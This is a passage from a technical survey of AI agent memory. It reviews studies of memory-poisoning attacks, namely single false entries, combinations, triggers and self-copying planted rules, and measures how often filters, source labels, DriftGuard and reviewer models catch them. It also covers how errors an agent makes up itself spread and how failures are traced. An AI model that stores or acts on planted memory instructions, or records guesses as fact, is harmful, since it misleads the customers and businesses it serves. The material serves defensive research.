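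Graphiti stored the text every time but retrieved it least often. Its search returns short facts about how things are related, and these can leave out an instruction that the full record contains.

For the last column, Yang and colleagues first filled each memory with about 48 harmless conversations and then mixed tasks from all four areas. The planted text competed with far more entries and was irrelevant to many of the tasks. Tests on an almost empty memory may therefore overstate the danger to an agent that has been in use for months. But a low rate per task adds up over many tasks. With Memora, the attacker steered only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least one task in 45% of the runs.

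The planted text also spread, because an agent that followed it wrote a record of what it had done, and that record could contain the attacker's rule. In the runs without the extra conversations, 37% to 63% of the retrievals that returned planted content included one of these later copies, depending on the memory system. Deleting the original entry would leave the copies in place, much as correcting the refund shop's memory entry left 360 false log lines behind.

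Yang and colleagues tuned the attack on GPT-5.6 Luna, but three other models were also vulnerable to it: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. MemoryDojo does not test any defences.

### Harm that no single entry contains

A natural defence is to examine each entry before saving it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested the limits of this with 1,227 cases in July 2026. They sort the attacks into three levels, which the refund shop can illustrate:

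1. **A single false entry.** "The return window is 60 days."
2. **A combination.** One entry reports that the shop has a partner scheme, another that partner orders have a 60-day window, and a third that a certain customer's orders belong to the scheme.
3. **A trigger.** An entry tells the agent to skip the receipt check during stocktaking week, and has no effect in any other week.

A checker that reads one entry at a time can compare the entry in the first case with the policy page. In the second case, none of the three entries authorises a refund, and a shop could honestly have recorded any of them. If the checker rejects such entries, it loses real information about partner schemes. If it accepts them, the agent may later retrieve all three together and pay the refund. The checker faces the same difficulty here as with identical traces, but one step earlier.

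Gao and colleagues measured such combinations by removing entries and running the task again. Let Δ<sub>*i*</sub> be the change in the agent's answer when entry *i* is missing, and Δ<sub>*ij*</sub> the change when both *i* and *j* are. The interaction between the two entries is

Ω<sub>*ij*</sub> = Δ<sub>*i*</sub> + Δ<sub>*j*</sub> − Δ<sub>*ij*</sub>.

Ω is zero when two entries contribute separately. If the harm needs both, removing either one stops it, so each Δ is 1 and Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Combination attacks averaged an Ω of 0.176, which suggests that entries usually interact but rarely depend on each other completely. When all the planted fragments got past the defences and the agent retrieved them together, they caused the harm 83.6% of the time.

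The ten models in the test included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and open models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and GLM families. All have newer successors, but the newer models in the test were not necessarily safer than the older ones. Without a defence, planted memories changed GPT-4o's behaviour in 54.7% of cases, the lowest rate, and GPT-5's in 66.9%, the highest.

### Checks before saving

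Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing prompt-injection filters also catch attempts to poison memory. They compared attacks that carry a visible instruction or pattern with attacks that look like ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures.

| Filter | Attacks caught | False alarms | Caught, visible pattern | Caught, looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
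| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model, did best, but it missed more than half of the attacks that look ordinary. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 61.6% and raised its false alarm rate to 2.7%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose one text in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 texts, PromptArmor would catch 68 of the 100 attacks and flag 999 harmless texts, so only one alarm in 16 would be real.

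Gao and colleagues tested checks on the memory entry itself. The first four columns of figures show how often planted memories changed the agent's behaviour. The last column shows the agent's accuracy on the same tasks with no planted memory.

| Defence | Single entry | Combination | Trigger | All | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 94.4% |
| Favour reliable sources in search | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% | 94.0% |
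| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 93.7% |
| Model judges entry before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% | 93.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 93.8% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks before saving have a structural blind spot for combinations and triggers. The figures support this for combinations, where both kinds of check left more than 40% of the original harm. The case is weaker for triggers, because the model judge cut trigger attacks by three quarters, about as much as it cut attacks with a single false entry. If an entry tells an agent to do something unusual in a particular week, a judge can detect that instruction before the week arrives.

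Each of these defences lowered normal accuracy by less than one percentage point, though another filter tested lowered it from 94.4% to 61.3%. Normal accuracy doesn't directly count honest updates that a check wrongly rejects. A consistency check that refused any entry contradicting an older one would have blocked a planted 60-day window, but it would also have blocked the shop's real change to 30 days and left the agent with the old window.

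### Source labels

Source labels could help with attacks that look ordinary, because the labels don't depend on an entry's wording. Favouring reliable sources, the second row in the table above, uses this idea. It cut combination attacks by two thirds but hardly affected the others. One likely reason is that a combination fails if the search misses even one fragment, while a lone entry can rank lower and still reach the agent.

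Pulipaka and colleagues tested a simpler label, marking the document as untrusted and telling the model not to form memories from it. They compared this with an automatically optimised warning in the developer's prompt, then let the attacker adapt to each defence. The table shows how often a model that controls its own memory saved the false memories meant to influence its answers.

| Model | No defence | Untrusted label | Label, adapted attack | Optimised warning | Warning, adapted attack |
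|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 78.8% | 67.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

The label worked almost perfectly on four models but poorly on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On those four, it kept working against the adapted attack, while the warning lost most of its effect on Kimi. With the warning, the models still saved what users directly asked them to save, so they lost little useful memory.

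Both defences are only text, like Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, so a model may not follow them. The runtime could instead enforce the label by refusing to save anything from an untrusted source, or holding it until the user confirms. Dash and colleagues recommend recording each entry's origin so the search can rank doubtful entries lower or quarantine them, but didn't test this.

The runtime also has to carry a memory entry's source label over to any new entry based on it. Otherwise, if an agent acts on a planted rule and then saves a summary of the session, planted content in the summary gets a trusted label because the agent is its immediate source.

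### DriftGuard: checking memories when the agent uses them

Some planted entries will get past every check before saving, but a system can examine them again when the agent retrieves them. Torres and colleagues propose AM-Sentry, which combines a policy for what gets saved with a screen on retrieved entries. They report that it greatly reduced their attack's success while keeping the agent useful.

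*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) uses a more elaborate method, because suspicious wording is a poor guide to which retrieved memory will cause harm. In the paper's example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One looks odd but is harmless, while another reads like routine guidance and contains an attacker's payment address. Removing each memory in turn and replaying the task would identify the harmful one, but replays are too slow to run while a user waits. DriftGuard therefore runs them in advance and trains a small model to predict the results.

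Preparation works as follows:

1. The researchers stop an agent just before an action and save its state, including the memories it has retrieved.
2. A language model rewrites one of those memories, removing any suspicious direction but keeping the useful facts.
3. From the same saved state, the agent finishes the task once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one.
4. The comparison gives four yes-or-no labels: whether the next action changed, whether an attack stopped succeeding, whether a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded.
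5. They run each comparison three times and keep the majority result for each label.
6. They train a model with seven billion parameters, based on Qwen2.5, to predict the four labels from information available before the action.

In normal use, the trained model assigns four probabilities to each retrieved memory. If the highest reaches a set threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent receives it. The agent then continues without a replay.

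At a threshold that flags 10% of harmless memories, DriftGuard caught 48% to 73% of the harmful ones, depending on the dataset and the agent's model. Claude Opus 5, given examples and asked to rank the same memories, caught 33% to 56%. Many of the flags were still wrong. In the MPBench data with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 41 of every 1,000 memories were harmful. DriftGuard would catch 23 of them and flag 96 harmless ones, so about one flag in five would be right. It rewrites flagged memories instead of deleting them, so a false alarm should usually do less harm than deleting a memory would.

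Pan and colleagues then used DriftGuard as a live defence against three attacks, including sleeper poisoning, on three sets of agent tasks. It cut the attacks' success rate from between 20% and 77% to between 3% and 6%, and the agents completed more of their real tasks in every setting. In the worst case, task success rose from 11.5% to 56.1%. The defence added 1.5 seconds per task, most of it for rewriting. That figure excludes the replays used in preparation, which take a lot of computing and may need repeating for a new kind of work.

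DriftGuard's performance depends heavily on its threshold. It rewrites almost every memory when the threshold is near zero, and the agent fails most of its tasks, but when the threshold is near one it rewrites almost none and the attacks succeed about as often as before. Pan and colleagues chose the threshold using test data similar to the tasks they would later defend, and they warn that the method may not work against new attacks or in other fields.

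DriftGuard learns from changing one memory at a time. That should work when the harm depends on every fragment in a combination, since rewriting any one of them stops it. But if the agent retrieves two copies of the same planted rule, rewriting one doesn't stop the harm, so neither would be labeled harmful. MemoryDojo suggests that such copies are common.

### Whether a reviewing model inherits the error

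A company might instead have a second language model review what the agent is about to do. If the reviewer reads the same planted memory, it could follow an instruction in that memory or treat false information there as true.

In the closest test, Pan and colleagues compared DriftGuard with a language model that inspects retrieved memories before the agent acts. With this auditor, attacks succeeded between 8.6% and 20.2% of the time. In every setting, it stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so reading planted text did not usually disable it. But it let through at least 1.7 times as many attacks as DriftGuard did and added 8.5 seconds per task.

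The auditor's job was to look for bad memories, which probably made it more suspicious than an ordinary reviewer. A reviewer that only checked whether an email matched the user's request and the agent's records would see the right colleague and an address that matched the one in memory, so it would have no reason to object.

Keeping the poisoned document away from the model that manages memory doesn't solve the problem either. In half of the storage tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a separate model managed the memory and saw the user's question and the assistant's reply, but not the document. It still saved between 46.5% and 82.5% of the memories aimed at agents' actions, except when the assistant was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The assistants had repeated the false claim in their replies, and the memory model accepted it.

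The choice of manager made a large difference. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the planted memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. The more cautious models often saved nothing in doubtful cases, so they may also lose useful memories.

None of these experiments showed a reviewer the same proposed action with and without the planted memory, a comparison that would measure how much of the agent's error the reviewer picks up from that memory. They also don't report whether the reviewer misses the same attacks that fool the agent. If it does, adding the reviewer helps less than its detection rate suggests, as with Luca Zanolini's payment monitors.

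## Invented facts that are stored and passed on

The planted memories in those experiments came from attackers, but an agent can also put false facts into its own memory. Suppose the refund shop sells a kettle with a one-year warranty. A customer asks how long the warranty lasts, and the agent looks up the product. The response cuts off before the warranty field, so the model guesses two years and tells the customer. The guess then becomes data:

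1. The runtime summarises the conversation as "told customer about the kettle's two-year warranty" and leaves out the failed lookup.
2. The memory system saves "kettle warranty: two years".
3. A month later, another customer reports a kettle that broke after 18 months. The agent retrieves the entry, sends a free replacement and logs "replaced under two-year warranty".
4. A purchasing agent reads the log and orders extra kettles to cover two years of replacements.

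After the first step, the saved text doesn't show that the model guessed. After the third step, two records agree on two years, which looks like confirmation even though both come from the same guess.

Models don't automatically accept what they find in memory. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues that presented the same wrong claim either as the model's own reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented as coming from outside their own reasoning. But the claims came from maths and logic problems, where a model can work out the right answer, which it can't do for a fact such as the length of a kettle's warranty.

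### How memory operations add and preserve errors

Each operation on a memory can create a false entry or keep an existing one alive. The kettle can illustrate all five:

| Operation | How it can introduce an error | How it can preserve one |
|---|---|---|
| Extract facts to save | Saves the guess without the failed lookup | Misses a customer's remark that the box says one year |
| Merge similar entries | Gives the kettle a similar toaster's warranty | Combines several copies of the guess into one entry |
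| Update an entry | Replaces a correct "one year" with the guess | Changes the entry's date but keeps the two years |
| Delete an entry | Removes the correct entry and keeps the guess | Removes the guess but leaves copies in logs |
| Retrieve entries for a task | Returns a different kettle's warranty | Returns the guess and misses the correction |

In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran four memory systems on long conversations from three public datasets to find where they fail. One system kept the conversation in the context window, one searched stored passages, and the other two were Mem0 and EverMemOS. The researchers collected 1,514 wrong answers. For 160 of these, 40 from each system, they identified the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer.

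The systems failed at different points. Retrieval errors were common in all three systems that search their memory, partly because each search returned only ten entries. In Mem0 and the context-window system, failures more often began when the system extracted or updated information. All four systems sometimes had the right information and still gave a wrong answer. Deng and colleagues found no deletion errors, but deletions made up only about 1% of Mem0's changes to its memory, and the datasets rarely test deletion.

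These cases don't show how often systems store invented facts. The error categories cover information that a system lost, damaged or failed to use, and none is specifically for information that a model made up. Each case also starts from a wrong answer, so a false entry that no question tested would not appear.

Information damaged during a memory update can still become a false record, even when the user said nothing false. In one example, Mem0 had stored that a man called Dave went to a car show "last weekend". When Dave later mentioned a different show, Mem0 changed the entry to "last Friday", so two visits became one. In another, it kept the description of an artwork but changed its date from August to October. GPT-5.4 wrote up these examples from the tracing results, and Deng and colleagues warn that some details may be slightly inaccurate. The newer Mem0 release that Murshed tested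 only adds entries, so it should avoid this kind of mistake.

The same write-up criticises Mem0 for saving only facts from the user's messages. That rule loses useful information, such as a list of music venues the assistant recommended. But it would also have kept the kettle guess out of memory, at least until a customer repeated it.

Small errors can accumulate when an agent repeatedly rewrites its memory, because each update starts from the previous version. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested this on memories that hold lessons from earlier tasks. Accuracy was 43.2% when the agent rewrote its lessons in place, 50.0% when it only added new ones, and 76.6% when it kept the full records of earlier attempts. Plain facts may degrade less than lessons, which require the model to generalise.

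A wrong record can also lead an agent to create more wrong records. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that use past tasks as examples. If an agent copies a flawed example and saves the result, it may then copy that result in a later task. AgentDriver, an agent that plans a car's movements, performed worse under every memory strategy than a version that received only error-free examples.

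### How long a stored mistake lasts

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, traced a single mistake through a conversation. They created 144 conversations of 15 turns, with a language model playing the user. In the third turn, they gave the assistant either a correct answer or one with a false statement, then followed both versions for 12 more turns. The assistants were two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B.

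The false statement entered memory in 125 of the 144 conversations for Qwen and 120 for OLMo, and the analysis includes only those conversations. In the next turn, the statement raised the share of replies containing the error by 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo. Twelve turns later, the increase had fallen to 4 points for Qwen and 7 for OLMo.

When the conversation moved on to other subjects, the error disappeared from the replies but often remained in memory. A direct question could still bring it back. A developer who watched only the replies could therefore conclude too early that the problem had gone.

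A mistake can also get back to the agent through the user, who may base the next question on it. To separate this route from memory, Xiao and colleagues put the error either only in the memory or only in the reply that the simulated user saw. The error generally had a stronger and longer-lasting effect when it was in the memory.

Whether the error lasted also depended on the type of memory. It gradually faded when the system kept rewriting one summary, but stayed when the system saved each exchange separately. Rewriting can therefore remove false memories as well as damage true ones, and a system that preserves its original records needs some way to mark the false ones.

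### Cascades and loops among several agents

When several agents work together, a false fact can spread between them in a message, file or log. Coding agents face a similar problem when they build on earlier work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier fixes.

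*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cascades, in which later steps use an earlier step's error, from *persistent interaction loops*, in which agents keep working on the same problem without making progress. The kettle guess causes a cascade, so a loop detector would miss it because nothing repeats.

EMFA, an October 2026 method, looks for the origin of a failure in both loops and cascades. When it searched only the loops, it found the right step in 1.7% of failures in one set of runs and 13.5% in another. With only the cascade analysis, the figures were 31.0% and 33.3%, and with both they were 32.8% and 50.0%.

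This comparison is about finding where a failure started, not stopping it. EMFA's loops include any repeated effort that a language model judges to be making no progress, not just the identical calls that a loop detector counts.

### Why the first mistake is hard to find

The shop might discover the kettle mistake only when it notices how much it spends on replacements. By then, most of the records agree with one another. The replacement follows from the memory entry, which matches the summary, which matches what the agent told the first customer. Someone can find the mismatch only by comparing that reply with the incomplete product lookup. If the runtime discarded raw tool results, as Biotrackr does, nobody can make that comparison.

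The earliest mistake in a log may not be the cause of the failure either, since an agent can make an error and correct it later. Researchers therefore look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

EMFA starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and works back through the log to trace the information used at that step. It then moves forward through the log, noting where an error enters, changes, spreads or gets corrected. This leaves up to four possible causes, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

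*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) introduces DuoTrace, a filter that shortens the log of a failed run before another method looks for the source of the failure. DuoTrace learns what successful runs look like and scores each step of the failed run by how unusual it is. It keeps the most unusual fifth of the steps, plus those directly connected to them. It gave the best results when combined with an existing method called CORRECT.

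Both studies used Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the decisive step and the agent responsible. The overall figures for random guessing and EMFA are weighted averages of the published results.

| Method | Right step, 58 longer runs | Right step, 126 mostly shorter runs | Right step, all | Right agent, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% | 14.4% | 23.7% |
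| FAMAS | 41.4% | 23.8% | 29.3% | 57.6% |
| EMFA | 32.8% | 50.0% | 44.6% | 69.0% |
| CORRECT | 20.7% | 51.6% | 41.9% | 62.5% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 31.0% | 58.7% | 50.0% | 72.3% |

Even the best method picked the wrong step half the time. All the methods were better at identifying the agent at fault, but an engineer who knows only that it was the refund agent still has to find the bad lookup. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy tends to fall as logs get longer. FAMAS, which reruns the task many times and compares the results, did best on the longer runs. Liao and colleagues left FAMAS out of their comparison because it requires the right answer. The methods used different language models, so small differences between them may not mean much.

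Memory systems produce even longer logs because a failure can begin many conversations earlier. In MemTrace, each system's logs exceeded a million tokens. Deng and colleagues' tool records what each operation read and produced, then has an AI agent follow the relevant information forward until it finds the fault. A second version searches the operations by text pattern instead. The table shows how often each method found the faulty operation using GPT-5.4.

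| Method | Context window | Stored passages | Mem0 | EverMemOS | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log at once | 0% | 52.5% | 5.0% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| MemTrace, following information | 20.0% | 65.8% | 59.2% | 7.5% | 38.1% |
| MemTrace, searching | 7.5% | 87.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 46.3% |

Reading the log in one pass worked badly on Mem0 because the method kept only the last 600,000 tokens, which cut off many of the early operations where Mem0's errors began. Searching worked better on EverMemOS, where more failures occurred during retrieval or answering.

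Both versions of MemTrace also have the correct answer to the failed question, which a company investigating a complaint may not have. The task is difficult for people too. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of the cases they both labelled.

### Replacing the record and running again

Once an engineer has a suspect record, a replay with that record changed, as in the refund example and DriftGuard's training, can test it. For the kettle, the test would work like this:

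1. Restore the agent and its tools to the moment before it decided on the free replacement.
2. Let it continue ten times with the memory unchanged.
3. Restore the same moment, change only "two years" to "one year", and let it continue ten times again.
4. Compare how often it sends a free replacement.

If the agent fails in nine of the first ten runs and in one of the second ten, the entry raised the failure rate by about 80 percentage points. If the old conversation summary is also in the context window, the engineer has to change that too, because the agent may still read "two years" there.

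This would show that the entry caused the replacement, but not how the entry arose. To test that, the engineer could rerun the first customer's question with a complete product lookup. If the agent then answers "one year", the cut-off response was the source of the entry.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in their November 2026 workshop paper that any claim that an agent's history caused its behaviour needs evidence from a test of this kind, or from an estimator checked against such tests. Someone who only reads a finished log can't tell whether a suspicious step caused the failure or just happened before it. Who&When defines the decisive error by what would happen if it were corrected, but EMFA uses a model to predict that outcome instead of rerunning the system. MemTrace doesn't rerun the system either. Xiao and colleagues did run such a test, by continuing conversations with and without the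 error.

The test also depends on accurately restoring the earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24. At a 20% failure rate, the two differed in 20 of the 24. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the problem.

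The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every restored run matched. None of the differences changed a task's final result, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would affect a language model.

Language models add their own variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared four pairs of identical requests with the same random seed on one commercial service, and the two outputs differed in every pair. An engineer who uses such a service has to run each version several times and compare failure rates.

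Deng and colleagues point out that in long-lived memory systems, correcting an early memory operation could mean replaying hundreds of later interactions, and repeating this for every suspect would take too much computation. A tracing tool could narrow the search first. The engineer would need 50 reruns for EMFA's four suspects, with ten for each suspect and ten unchanged runs.

### Repairing the record as well as the action

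Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of repairing only part of the problem. Three turns after the mistake, they restored a clean version of the conversation, the memory or both. They then measured how much more often Qwen gave the wrong answer to direct questions than in a run without the mistake.

| What they repaired | Remaining increase in wrong answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 points | – |
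| Conversation only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Repairing only the conversation helped least because the agent could read the false statement again from memory, while repairing only the memory left the mistake in the conversation. The researchers had clean versions of both from the run without the error, but a company would first have to work out what the memory should have contained.

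Deng and colleagues found a similar problem when they used an automated system to improve Mem0's instructions. When the system received MemTrace's diagnosis of which operation had failed, Mem0's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When it received only the final answering step, accuracy fell to 44.7%. In the second case, the system also had to change all three sets of instructions at once, which may explain part of the drop.

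If the shop only cancels the wrong replacement, the memory entry remains, and the next customer with an 18-month-old kettle will get one too. The shop also has to correct the entry and, as in the refund case, the records that depend on it, which here are the log and the purchasing agent's order. It then has to change how the agent handles incomplete lookups, or the model could make the same guess again.

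## Controlling the sources: freshness limits, certification and data contracts

Correcting an agent's memory doesn't help for long if the next lookup returns the same wrong value. Many of the facts an agent uses come from tables and documents that other people and programs maintain, and these can be wrong before the agent reads them. Data teams already have ways to control these sources, and the companies that sell those controls argue that agents need them too.

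### Atlan's argument

Atlan sells a data catalogue, a searchable record of an organisation's tables, what they mean and who is responsible for them. A harness is the software that runs an agent, including its instructions, tool connections and guardrails. In *Data Quality for AI Agent Harnesses*, Winks (2026) makes the company's case that a harness governs what an agent does with its inputs but cannot assess the inputs themselves.

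In her example, an agent queries a table called `q4_revenue_final`, which last received new data in January. The query is valid, the result has the expected format, and the harness logs a successful call, but three months of transactions and adjustments are missing. She concludes that the fix is governed data, "not a better harness". MongoDB, a database company, similarly argues that when an agent recommends a discontinued product, better prompts and guardrails are "almost certainly aimed at the wrong layer".

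Much of this follows from the refund example, where a guardrail that used only the trace couldn't distinguish a true 60-day window from a false one. But Atlan's own product contradicts Winks's further claim that a harness can't detect stale data "by design". In *Agent Harness Failures*, she explains that a harness can query Atlan before it selects a table, to check whether the table is certified and its data fresh. She also calls the gap "a data governance connectivity problem", which is a better description.

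A company therefore needs both a timestamp that records a table's age and a rule that uses it to stop queries on stale data. It still makes sense to enforce the rule close to the data, because one control there covers every agent that reads the table, while a rule in the harness covers only the agents that run on that harness.

### Freshness limits and two kinds of time

A freshness limit sets how old a table's data may be. It works like this:

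1. The table's owner chooses a limit, such as 24 hours.
2. A program regularly reads the latest timestamp in the table.
3. It subtracts that timestamp from the current time.
4. If the result exceeds the limit, the program warns the owner, flags the table or blocks access to it.

The result depends on which timestamp the program reads. *Load time* is when the data arrived in the table, and *event time* is when the event it describes happened.

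Suppose the refund shop's purchasing agent looks up the kettle supplier's prices before it orders. The supplier uploaded a price file every day until three months ago, when it moved to a new system. An hourly job copies the newest file into a table, so it has been copying the same file ever since.

| Timestamp | Age | Result with a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Last load | 10 minutes | Pass |
| Newest price in the table | 92 days | Fail |

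A check on load time would have noticed if the job had crashed. Because the job works perfectly, the old prices look new.

Event time can also be misleading. If the table combined prices from 20 suppliers and one feed broke, the other 19 would keep the table's newest date current, so the program has to check each supplier separately. A single price with the year mistyped as 2062 would make the table look fresh for decades.

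It is also hard to tell a broken feed from a quiet one. If events arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance that a working feed has been silent for at least time *t* is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. To keep that chance below α, the limit has to be at least

*t* = ln(1/α) / λ.

With α at 1%, a shop that receives ten orders an hour can set a limit of about 28 minutes, though it would need a longer one at night. A supplier that changes its prices once a month on average would need a limit of about 4.6 months, so the shop's 92-day failure would go unnoticed. It would be better for the supplier to send a dated file every day, even if no price has changed, so that the program can check the file's date instead of waiting for a new price.

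### Certification and deprecation flags

Agents often choose a table by its name, description and columns, which can lead them to one that nobody should use. In another of Winks's examples, an agent assesses customers using a table called `customer_risk_score`, whose scores are three months old because an upstream change silently stopped its updates. Table names don't help much, since `customer_risk_score_v2` is the outdated table in one of her illustrations and the recommended replacement in another.

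Certification gives the agent something more reliable to go by:

1. The owner checks a table and marks it as certified in the catalogue.
2. When a better table replaces it, the owner marks the old one as deprecated and names the replacement.
3. A server between the agent and the database returns only certified tables when the agent searches. Atlan's server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.
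4. If the agent asks for a deprecated table, the server refuses and supplies the name of the replacement.

This works only if the agent has to go through the server. An agent with its own database password could query the old table directly.

A certification can also go out of date. A table that passed a review in January may stop updating in February, so the certification should expire after a set time or when the table fails a freshness check. Documents can have expiry dates too, which might have flagged Amazon's outdated wiki page.

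### Data contracts

A data contract is an agreement between the team that produces a table and the people or programs that use it. It lists the columns, their types and permitted values, and often how frequently the data updates. Software can test it before a change reaches anyone:

1. The producing team keeps the contract in a file alongside the code that builds the table.
2. A developer proposes a change, such as storing refunds in cents instead of dollars.
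3. An automated test builds a trial version of the table and compares it with the contract.
4. The contract allows refunds of up to 500, and the test finds one of 12,000. The change fails, and the developer has to fix it or agree a new contract with the table's users.

Contracts are better at catching changes in form than changes in meaning. Suppose the "delivered on" column starts to hold the date a parcel left the warehouse. It still contains valid dates, so the test passes, but the refund agent now counts too many days since delivery.

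Winks describes a similar mistake in which an agent's report to a company's board overstated revenue by 18%. The agent used a definition of quarterly revenue that didn't reflect a change to the fiscal calendar six weeks earlier. Atlan recommends a business glossary, the official list of what such terms mean, as a remedy for wrong definitions, but nobody had updated this company's glossary. A contract could have caught the error if somebody had turned the definition into a testable rule, for example that the total must match the finance department's ledger.

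Winks also blames missing data contracts for a $2 million loss at an unnamed financial firm, where one system recorded "J. Smith" and another "John A. Smith". But she says the agent matched customers by ID number, so it is unclear why the difference in names mattered.

### Lineage

Suppose the purchasing agent reads the supplier's prices only indirectly, through a reorder table that a program rebuilds every morning from the price table and the previous day's sales. The prices in the reorder table are 92 days old, but the table passes a load-time check because it is new, and an event-time check because it contains the previous day's sales.

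Lineage is a record of which tables feed which others. When the price table fails its check, a program uses the lineage to flag every table built from it, then every table built from those, and so on until it finds no more. The purchasing agent then gets a warning about the reorder table. PACMI follows links between memories in much the same way.

The program can also calculate a date for the reorder table. Let *D*(*x*) be the date up to which table *x* is complete. For a table built from *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*n*</sub>,

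*D*(*x*) = min(*D*(*y*<sub>1</sub>), …, *D*(*y*<sub>*n*</sub>)).

The reorder table is therefore only as current as its oldest input, however recently the program rebuilt it.

This rule is sometimes too strict. Wrong prices don't affect a table that takes only the supplier's address from the price file, and column-level lineage, which tracks individual columns, can leave that table unflagged. Lineage can also miss a link. If an employee copies prices into a spreadsheet and later uploads it by hand, the record may stop at the spreadsheet, and anything built from it won't be flagged.

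After a mistake, the shop can follow the same links to find the orders that relied on the old prices, as long as the record includes what each agent read.

### How often bad data is the cause

Atlan's case also depends on how many failures come from data. Winks attributes 27% of the failures of agents in production to data quality. The figure comes from Digital Applied's *Why 88% of AI Agents Fail Production* (2026), which instead counts the reasons agent projects stalled *before* production. Its data-quality category covers stale data along with missing fields, duplicates and inconsistent formats. It refers to "hundreds of AI agent initiatives" without explaining how it assigned a cause to each.

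Winks adds that data quality causes nearly three times as many failures as harness design, but Digital Applied has no category for harness design. The ratio fits Digital Applied's figure of 9% for integration complexity, which is a different problem: the difficulty of connecting an agent to other systems.

The estimate in Digital Applied's title, that 88% of agent projects never reach production, is also doubtful. TechTarget's *Context is king as agents evolve, but problems persist* cites research by the analyst firm ISG, which found that about a third of 1,200 AI projects were moving into production at the end of 2025, up from 17% a year earlier.

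In her other article, Winks attributes about 55% of failures to data and context, 25% to execution and 20% to architecture, but gives no source for the split. She argues that four well-known failures "point to data, not models", but she puts only one of them in the data category. In that case, Google's search feature recommended glue on pizza because of an old Reddit joke. She classes a database deletion at Replit as an architecture problem and the other two as execution problems, including a LangSmith outage that began with an expired security certificate. These four chosen examples neither support nor disprove the 55% figure.

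The same article cites an estimate by memU, which sells agent memory, that context drift causes about 65% of enterprise AI failures. Winks warns that memU published no methodology, but later repeats the figure without the warning. The page she cites, memU's *What Is AI Context Drift?*, no longer contained the figure in November 2026 and stated that "No study gives a single failure rate for it." The page uses "context drift" to mean that an agent loses track of its goal during a long session, and Kim's *65% of Enterprise AI Failures Trace Back to Context Drift* uses the term similarly. A freshness limit on a table would not address that problem.

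Winks also says research found that a retrieval system can become "confidently wrong about a third of what users ask" within three months. MongoDB traces the phrase to a blog post by Glen Rhodes, and the lines MongoDB quotes include no measurement.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published by the data security company Cyera, is a larger collection of cases. Halamish and Tokarev filtered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 with a language model, then reviewed the results by hand, leaving 344 verified incidents, 188 of them with no outside attacker. They sorted the incidents by harm rather than cause, so the collection doesn't show how many involved stale data. Their categories also add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither 344 nor 188.

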